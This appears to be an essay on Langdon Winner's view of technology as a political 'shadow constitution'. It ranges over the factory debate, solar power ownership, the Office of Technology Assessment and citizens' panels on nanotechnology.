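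Banking shows how hard it is to separate the technical and legal causes of centralisation. Winner's colleagues had expected electronic transfers to favour large institutions, and the number of American commercial banks did fall from about 14,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 4,000 by the early 2020s. But during the same period, the states and then Congress removed most of the laws that had kept banks from expanding across state lines. Electronic networks made a national bank easier to run, but in Winner's terms, the official constitution had to change before the technical one could take full effect.

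Cheap communication over the internet evidently made both decentralised and centralised arrangements possible, although the internet looked for a time like a clear exception to the trend towards centralisation. The 2010 blog essay granted that the internet had made organising much easier and allowed small, scattered groups to produce things together outside the market. It added that the same tools had produced new kinds of centralisation and monitoring, through services run by companies such as Google and Facebook and used by hundreds of millions of people. Explaining why centralisation and monitoring became so prominent requires an account of ownership, advertising and law as well as technology.

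### Why did factories have bosses?

Economic historians disagree about whether factory owners adopted hierarchy because it was productive. In "What Do Bosses Do?" (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that owners divided labour and built factories mainly to secure their own position.

Marglin began with Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation. Smith thought this saved the time lost in moving between tasks. Marglin replied that one worker could save the same time by straightening wire one day and sharpening points the next. Splitting the tasks between people made them depend on the merchant, because workers who could make only part of a pin had nothing to sell without him. On Marglin's account, the factory then solved a problem of discipline. Spinners and weavers at home chose their own hours and sometimes kept back material. Under a supervisor they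 worked longer and harder, so the owner's profits could rise even if an hour of equal effort produced no more cloth.

The economic historian David Landes answered in "What Do Bosses Really Do?" (1986). He argued that dividing the work did reduce costs, because an employer could hire cheaper labour for the simple tasks and pay for skill only where it was needed. Merchants had wanted closer supervision long before the industrial revolution, but workshops that gathered hand workers under one roof struggled to compete with cottages, which cost the merchant little. In Landes's view, factories prevailed when powered machinery made them cheaper.

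If Landes is right, the factory is close to being an inherently political technology, because workers had to gather around the engine, as in Engels's cotton mill, and the equipment brought a hierarchy with it. That would support Winner's claim that technical systems create authority, but it would also limit what reform could achieve without giving up some output.

If Marglin is right, authority came first and owners chose methods that preserved it. The factory would then be a flexible technology, and a more democratic factory might have been just as productive. This would support Winner's hopes for redesign but somewhat weaken his story of unnoticed political change, because the owners would have known that they were deciding who should rule.

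Factories multiplied with powered machinery, which supports Landes's account of why they spread. Marglin could still be right about why owners welcomed factories and why they gave workers so little say once the machines were running. Winner's remark that industry was a "godsend for inequality" fits a mixed answer, in which machines gave owners a reason for some coordination and owners used that reason to justify much more authority.

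### A shadow constitution

Martijntje Smits called her chapter on Winner "Technology as a Shadow Constitution". It appeared in *American Philosophy of Technology: The Empirical Turn* (2001), a collection about philosophers who had turned from Technology in general to particular technologies. The title puts the theme of "Technē and Politeia" at the centre of Winner's work, and "shadow" conveys better than "second" that the public seldom sees this constitution. Smits also wrote that Winner's feelings about Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of a technological society that drives itself, "oscillate between love and hate", which helps to explain why readers still argue over whether Winner is a determinist.

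Richard Sclove developed the idea most directly. In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), he argued that technologies are a kind of social structure, because like laws they help to define and regulate how people live together. If citizens are entitled to a say in their laws, they should therefore have one in their technologies too. Sclove also proposed criteria for judging designs, which Winner's essay does not. One is that communities should avoid technologies that establish authoritarian relations, and another is that they should seek a degree of local economic self-reliance. These criteria supply the standard that the technical constitution lacks. But they depend on Sclove's demanding idea of democracy, in which citizens take an active part in decisions, so someone content to vote every few years could reject many of them.

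Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, combined Winner's concern with power and the constructivists' evidence of choice. In work from the early 1990s that Brey summarises, he argued that modern technology embodies values that promote hierarchy, but that it could be more democratic if more groups took part in shaping it. One of his favourite examples was Minitel, the network of home terminals that the French telephone authority introduced in the 1980s to distribute information. Users turned it into a medium for talking to one another, which its planners had not intended. The case suggests that users can sometimes amend a technical system after it is built, though a railway's route is much harder to change than the use of a terminal.

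Feenberg thought constructivism needed a theory of power. In *Critical Constructivism*, he traces the climate crisis, information technology's threats to liberty, and declining faith in science to the "exorbitant exercise of capitalist power" over technical development. Winner's essay is vaguer about capitalism. It names financiers and corporations, but its five features could equally describe a state-owned industry. The essay therefore applies more widely than Feenberg's argument but says less about the system builders' motives.

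The most recent reassessment is *Arrangements of Power* (2026), a volume on Winner's legacy edited by Fox and Cressman. Its opening chapter, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026), argues that philosophers read Winner's 1980 essay in isolation and so learned to look for the effects of single objects. The usual example is the low bridges on Long Island, which Winner said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses carrying poor and Black passengers. Longo and Coeckelbergh call such study "ontic", Martin Heidegger's term for facts about particular things. They want to add an "ontological" question about how technologies help to make politics possible.

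Longo and Coeckelbergh draw mainly on Hannah Arendt, who compared the world of made things to a table, which both joins and separates the people sitting around it. Without durable things in common, people would have little to discuss or dispute. On this reading, Longo and Coeckelbergh argue, Moses's bridges stopped buses and also helped to build a world in which segregation was an ordinary part of life.

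Longo and Coeckelbergh find this side of Winner in "Technologies as Forms of Life", the first chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*. "Technē and Politeia" would have served them at least as well, since a politeia is both a way of life and the setting in which citizens act. In it, Winner also names several of the people who built the infrastructure and profited from it, and he holds them responsible. An inquiry into the conditions of all politics, such as Longo and Coeckelbergh's, could easily overlook the role of particular people.

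The same chapter extends the argument to social media algorithms. Some scholars have compared them to Moses's bridges because they sort people and control what they can reach. Longo and Coeckelbergh think the likeness is limited. A bridge stays as its builders left it, while a machine-learning system keeps adjusting to what its users do. They accept that platforms also have stable parts, such as their moderation policies. But if the changing parts matter most, algorithms don't fit Winner's comparison well, because it relies on technical systems lasting as long as good laws.

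## What did Winner want done, and how have his proposals fared?

The men who built the technical constitution seldom asked what kind of society they were creating. Winner thought that by the 1980s Americans could hardly raise the question in public. They would consider limiting a technology if it threatened health or safety, used up a vital resource, damaged the environment, endangered wild species, or caused social strain "of an exaggerated kind". Otherwise they talked about growth, competitiveness and prosperity.

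The colleagues who had found that electronic funds transfer could shift power to large banks were also worried about privacy, and they asked Winner how to convey the dangers to scholars and policy makers. He jokingly advised them to show that heavy exposure to electronic transfers "causes cancer in laboratory animals". He thought critics who could not point to a physical catastrophe might as well keep quiet. He then asks whether Americans still share any ends besides "the desire to be affluent while avoiding the risk of cancer". The reader at The New Atlantis who found the chapter elusive picked out this story and doubted that the debate had progressed much in the following twenty-five years.

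Winner drew his main evidence from the energy studies of the 1970s. A Ford Foundation group decided to treat energy as "an economic variable, rather than something requiring special analysis", so it had only to compare costs. Even dissenters relied on cost arguments. Amory Lovins, the best-known advocate of small-scale renewable energy, believed that conventional power systems led to technocracy and repression. He conceded that choosing energy on social grounds might look like a "heroic decision" to pay more for a better society, but he assured readers that the socially attractive system was "also cheaper and easier". Winner asks what Lovins would have done if it had cost more. He compares efficiency to a Trojan horse in which reformers hide their real aims, and warns that "even soldiers of virtue eventually suffocate" if they stay inside too long.

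This is a little hard on Lovins, who said openly that the social consequences mattered most. People who disagree about the good society can still agree about an electricity bill, so an argument from cost may persuade people who don't care about technocracy. But costs change, and the same argument may later support the other side.

### Judging a technology as a form of rule

Winner suggests that every political philosophy needs certain technologies to put it into practice, and that every important technology involves political commitments that a careful observer can identify. A citizen could therefore examine a regime of instrumentality, such as broadcast television or the petroleum industry, much as a political theorist examines a monarchy. Winner contrasts this with the usual study of a technology's "impacts" and wants people to evaluate the structure they would live in.

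When a new system was proposed, citizens or their representatives would ask who would gain power and who would lose it. They would also ask whether the system was compatible with equality, social justice and the common good, and with their idea of what their society should be. They would then shape the equipment and the organisation around it to suit the answers. If the technology was inherently political in a way unfriendly to those values, they would exclude it altogether. Winner accepts that this process would sometimes mean rejecting the most efficient option. It would also require institutions in which experts and citizens "regularly meet face to face".

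He wants people to make these decisions at a technology's founding. The British scholar David Collingridge had described the difficulty with this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This problem applies only partly to Winner's questions, because planners have to settle some matters of power in advance. Anyone designing a plutonium store, for example, must decide who will guard it. But nobody examining the first cars could have judged the suburbs that people later built around them.

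Winner wants technologies to fit a "widely shared notion of a society worthy of our care and loyalty", but he does not say what a divided society should do, or how large a majority it would need to ban one. If a country narrowly votes to forbid nuclear power, the losing side also has to live under an energy regime it did not choose.

### One solar plant or 14,300 roofs

Winner's worked example is solar electricity, which was still too expensive for general use when he wrote. He describes three ways to organise it: large solar farms connected to the existing grid, separate systems on the roofs of homes and other buildings, or medium-sized installations shared by a neighbourhood. He then asks how large the systems should be, who should own and manage them, and whether users should help balance supply and demand.

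The choice is easier to see with numbers. A solar farm with a capacity of 100 megawatts has the same capacity as about 14,300 home systems of 7 kilowatts each. The costs below are approximate American prices from the early 2020s, before subsidies:

| | One 100-megawatt plant | 14,300 home systems |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Several hundred acres, usually rural | Existing roofs |
| Usual owner | A power company or investors | Householders or a leasing company |
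| Day-to-day control | A professional operator | Mostly automatic equipment |
| Cost to install | A little over $100 million | Around $400 million |

The large plant also produces more electricity from the same capacity, because its panels usually turn to follow the sun. Home systems need somewhat less transmission, and their owners avoid buying power at retail prices, so the table overstates the disadvantage to a household. Even so, it is now difficult to defend rooftop solar on Lovins's grounds, as the cheaper choice.

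Winner would prefer a system that helps to build "the technical infrastructure of freedom" to one that merely supplies the cheapest kilowatt, but he would not ask anyone to make "exorbitant economic sacrifices". The difference on these figures is about $20,000 a house. Winner gives no way of deciding whether that is exorbitant, and a society using his tests would have to put some price on dispersed ownership.

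Installing solar panels on many homes also does not guarantee that households control them. A family may lease its panels from a company that owns the equipment on thousands of roofs and controls it remotely. In Winner's terms, such a system has decentralised hardware under a centralised institution.

Winner predicted that solar power would show the same "institutional and physical centralization" as other modern technologies. Government researchers were looking for the cheapest form of solar electricity, and oil companies had bought many of the small firms in the field. His prediction combines claims about where panels stand, who owns them and who makes them, and these claims have had different outcomes.

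Winner was mostly right about the location of solar generation in the United States. In 2024, installations of at least one megawatt produced roughly 70 percent of the country's solar electricity. Small systems, many of them on the roofs of homes and businesses, supplied the rest, so solar power is still far more dispersed than nuclear power. Worldwide, homes and businesses have accounted for about two fifths of new solar capacity in recent years. About a third of Australian houses have panels.

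Ownership has depended heavily on law and finance. Companies own most of the large American solar plants, and in the early 2010s leasing companies owned more than half of new home systems. In Germany, a 2000 law guaranteed small producers a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. By 2012, private citizens and farmers owned nearly half of the country's renewable capacity. The German case shows that Winner was right to think people had a choice, but also that they could make it by changing the payment rules without changing the panel.

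Winner was wrong about the oil companies, which do not dominate the solar industry, though some still own solar farms. ARCO owned the world's leading solar manufacturer in the 1980s but sold it to Siemens around 1990. Exxon had already left the business, and BP closed its panel-making division in 2011. Manufacturing did become highly concentrated, but in China, which Winner did not mention. By the early 2020s China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at each main stage of making panels. This gives Chinese firms and officials considerable power over new construction, but less power over existing systems than an oil exporter has over its customers, because a panel needs no fuel and can run for decades.

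4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) adds the question of which workers can interrupt the energy supply. It draws on *Carbon Democracy*, in which Timothy Mitchell argues that coal miners, railway workers and dockers won votes and labour rights because their strikes could paralyse an economy. But Victor Seow's study of Fushun, a Chinese coal city, describes successive Japanese and Chinese governments that relied on coal without becoming democracies of that kind. The comparison supports Winner's caution about solar power, because if coal did not produce the same politics everywhere, there is little reason to expect sunlight to do so.

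### Who gets to choose?

Larry Hickman, an American philosopher in the tradition of John Dewey, replied to the essay in *Techne and Politeia Revisited* (1996). He reads Winner as advising people to choose technologies "so that things go our way", and asks who would do the choosing. If enlightened philosophers of technology did it, he asks how they would persuade everyone else to share their goals. He also asks how anyone would overcome the enormous momentum of existing systems.

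Winner partly answers the question about who chooses by saying that citizens or their representatives should decide. But Hickman had just recalled the Soviet planners who chose technologies to produce a society they were already sure was best, and matching technology to political ends, as Winner proposes, does not by itself rule out that approach. The question about momentum is harder for him, because deciding on a technology when it is first introduced helps with the next one but does little about the highways and power grids that people already have.

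Hickman would instead give up the idea of a fixed goal. Dewey thought that people develop standards for judging a practice by engaging in it, as farmers learn what good farming is from farming. He regarded democracy as a method of learning from experience, closely related to that of science. On this view, no one can write a recipe for a technological revolution in advance. Citizens would work towards it through schools, local newspapers, workplaces, courts and various levels of government, revising their aims as they learned.

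This is a better answer to disagreement than Winner's, because people can try something together without first agreeing on the ideal society. But it does not solve the problem of momentum. Learning by trial requires being able to undo mistakes, and a town can change its school timetable much more easily than its power supply. Winner later offered a principle that would help, when he told Congress in 2003 that technologies should be "judged superior if the consequences of their use are reversible". A Deweyan could use this principle to decide which experiments to begin.

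Winner had by then written that citizens have nowhere to make such choices. In "Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order" (1992), he argues that the ancients kept technology apart from politics because they distrusted it, while modern liberals do so because they trust the market to turn private invention into public benefit. The Frailest Thing's *Langdon Winner On the Separation of Technology and Politics* quotes his conclusion that there is "no moral community or public space" for deliberating about technology and acting together. Without one, he says, public debate consists of "futile rituals of expert advice" and endless moral disagreement. Part of Winner's answer to Hickman's question about who chooses is therefore that citizens currently have no role that lets them choose.

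*Political Artifacts In Scandinavia* (Winner, 1994) gives the example of American West Coast longshoremen, whose union was left-wing and had often won strikes. When shipping companies mechanised cargo handling after the Second World War, they presented the machines as finished designs. The union could bargain over wages and staffing but not over design, and it ended up negotiating cash settlements for early retirement. Some of the men moved to a fishing community, where larger, electronically equipped trawlers then made their small boats uncompetitive.

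Winner contrasted this with Scandinavian projects of the 1970s and 1980s in which workers helped design the systems they would use. In one, called UTOPIA, newspaper print workers and computer scientists together developed page-layout tools. He admired the principle that a say in design "derives from citizenship, not just property ownership". But he admitted that an outsider could not easily tell how widespread the projects were or whether they had succeeded on balance. He also conceded that moving freight efficiently seemed to require huge ships and computer-controlled cranes, and wondered what alternative could have preserved the longshoremen's way of life. If there was no workable alternative, a say in design would have been worth much less to them.

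### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States once had a public body for studying new technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972, after the national academies of science and engineering had called for organised study of technology's likely consequences. Over the next two decades it published hundreds of reports on subjects such as energy, computing and transport.

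In the year Congress authorised the Office of Technology Assessment, Winner published an essay attacking technology assessment as unable to deal with the deepest questions about technology, according to Bennett's *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (2021). He wanted wider participation in technical planning, which he said in 1977 should be open as far as possible to those "destined to experience the final products" (quoted in Brown, *Can Technologies Represent Their Publics*).

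The office never did this. Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, the text of a prize lecture he gave in 2020, recalls that proposals to include ordinary citizens made little progress because the office existed to advise Congress. He attended a couple of its meetings, including one in Washington about the privacy of computer data. Scholars and policy experts sat at an inner rectangle of tables, surrounded by observers, many from businesses with a stake in the subject. He remembers that the observers thought assessment was fine as long as Congress did not interfere with profitable plans. This is one participant's memory of a couple of meetings, but it fits his complaint that technical expertise and commercial interests were represented and the public was not.

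After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they ended the office's funding, and it closed in 1995. Winner blames the free-market politics of Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House. He thinks Gingrich's party wanted to stop people from imagining a larger public role in technology, since the office itself "was never especially consequential". The office's opponents said that Congress was cutting its own budget and could get similar advice elsewhere. Some Republicans, notably Amo Houghton of New York, fought to keep the office open.

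Similar bodies survived in Europe, and Winner suggests that conditions for them are better in strong social democracies. Denmark's experience only partly supports this. Its Board of Technology developed the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people questions experts and writes a report. But the Danish government withdrew its funding in 2011, and the board had to continue as an independent foundation.

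### Citizens' panels in law and in practice

Winner came closest to seeing his proposal enacted in 2003, when the U.S. House Committee on Science asked him to testify about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. According to the hearing record, he recommended small panels of disinterested citizens, selected much like juries. They would read documents, hear researchers and critics, deliberate, and write policy advice. He warned Congress against relying on professional ethicists, who "rarely say 'no.'" He also argued that public involvement could help a technology succeed, citing nuclear power, whose planners hid its problems and lost public support when people discovered them.

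In his abridged testimony (Talbott and Winner 2003), Winner suggested that the first panels ask whether military uses of nanotechnology would make Americans safer and whether industrial uses would create or eliminate jobs. A study of toxicity would not address either question.

A month after the hearing, Winner reported with surprise that the House bill included the panels. He heard during the summer that the Senate had removed them, but the final law restored some of the language. On his blog, Technopolis (2004), he called it "one small step for American democracy". He also worried that officials might hold "counterfeit" panels that consulted only experts and special interests.

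The wording of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* left room for that. The Act requires regular public discussions, but it lists citizens' panels as only one possible format, alongside consensus conferences and educational events, and lets officials choose. They could arguably comply by holding only educational events. Another clause is stronger than Winner suggests in his blog post, since it requires the council overseeing the programme to consider suggestions from these discussions. The council does not have to accept them or explain why it has not.

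The federal programme held a workshop on public participation in May 2006. A larger experiment followed in March 2008, when researchers at North Carolina State University and Arizona State's Center for Nanotechnology in Society organised the first National Citizens' Technology Forum. They chose 74 people, roughly representative of the public, to discuss using nanotechnology and related techniques to enhance human abilities.

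The participants became more cautious as they learned more. Before deliberating, 82 percent were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks, and afterwards 66 percent were, according to *Study shows increased education on nanotech, human enhancement increases public concerns* (2008). In a group of 74, that is a change of about a dozen people, too few to conclude much about the country. But it suggests that a panel would not simply approve whatever researchers presented to it.

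Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, called the event a proof of concept because it showed that organisers could run a consensus conference across three time zones and within American political norms. It did not show that such a conference could influence a decision. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that recruiters told participants they would produce recommendations for policy makers, but that no formal link connected the recommendations to any policy maker's decisions. The public-participation clause was still in the act when Congress amended it in December 2022, although the act had authorised specific funding only to 2008.

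In his 2020 lecture, Winner proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. The members, perhaps chosen at random, would do research and organise public debates. Bennett connects the plan to Winner's teacher Sheldon Wolin, who thought that democracy is most vital when people break through established boundaries and that institutions tend to tame it. Winner's councils would try to sustain that vitality through permanent institutions, but if Wolin was right, they might gradually lose it.

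The councils would also need Congress's attention, but Winner does not say whether members would have to respond to their reports. Without such a duty, the 435 councils could repeat the experience of the 2008 forum on a much larger scale. In a postscript of July 2021, Winner wrote that his hopes for combining democratic deliberation with the shaping of technology seemed "more remote than ever". The nearest replacement for the office that Congress abolished in 1995 is a science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, set up in 2019. The team writes technology assessments with help from outside experts, which restores much of the old office's work but not the public role that Winner had wanted to add.
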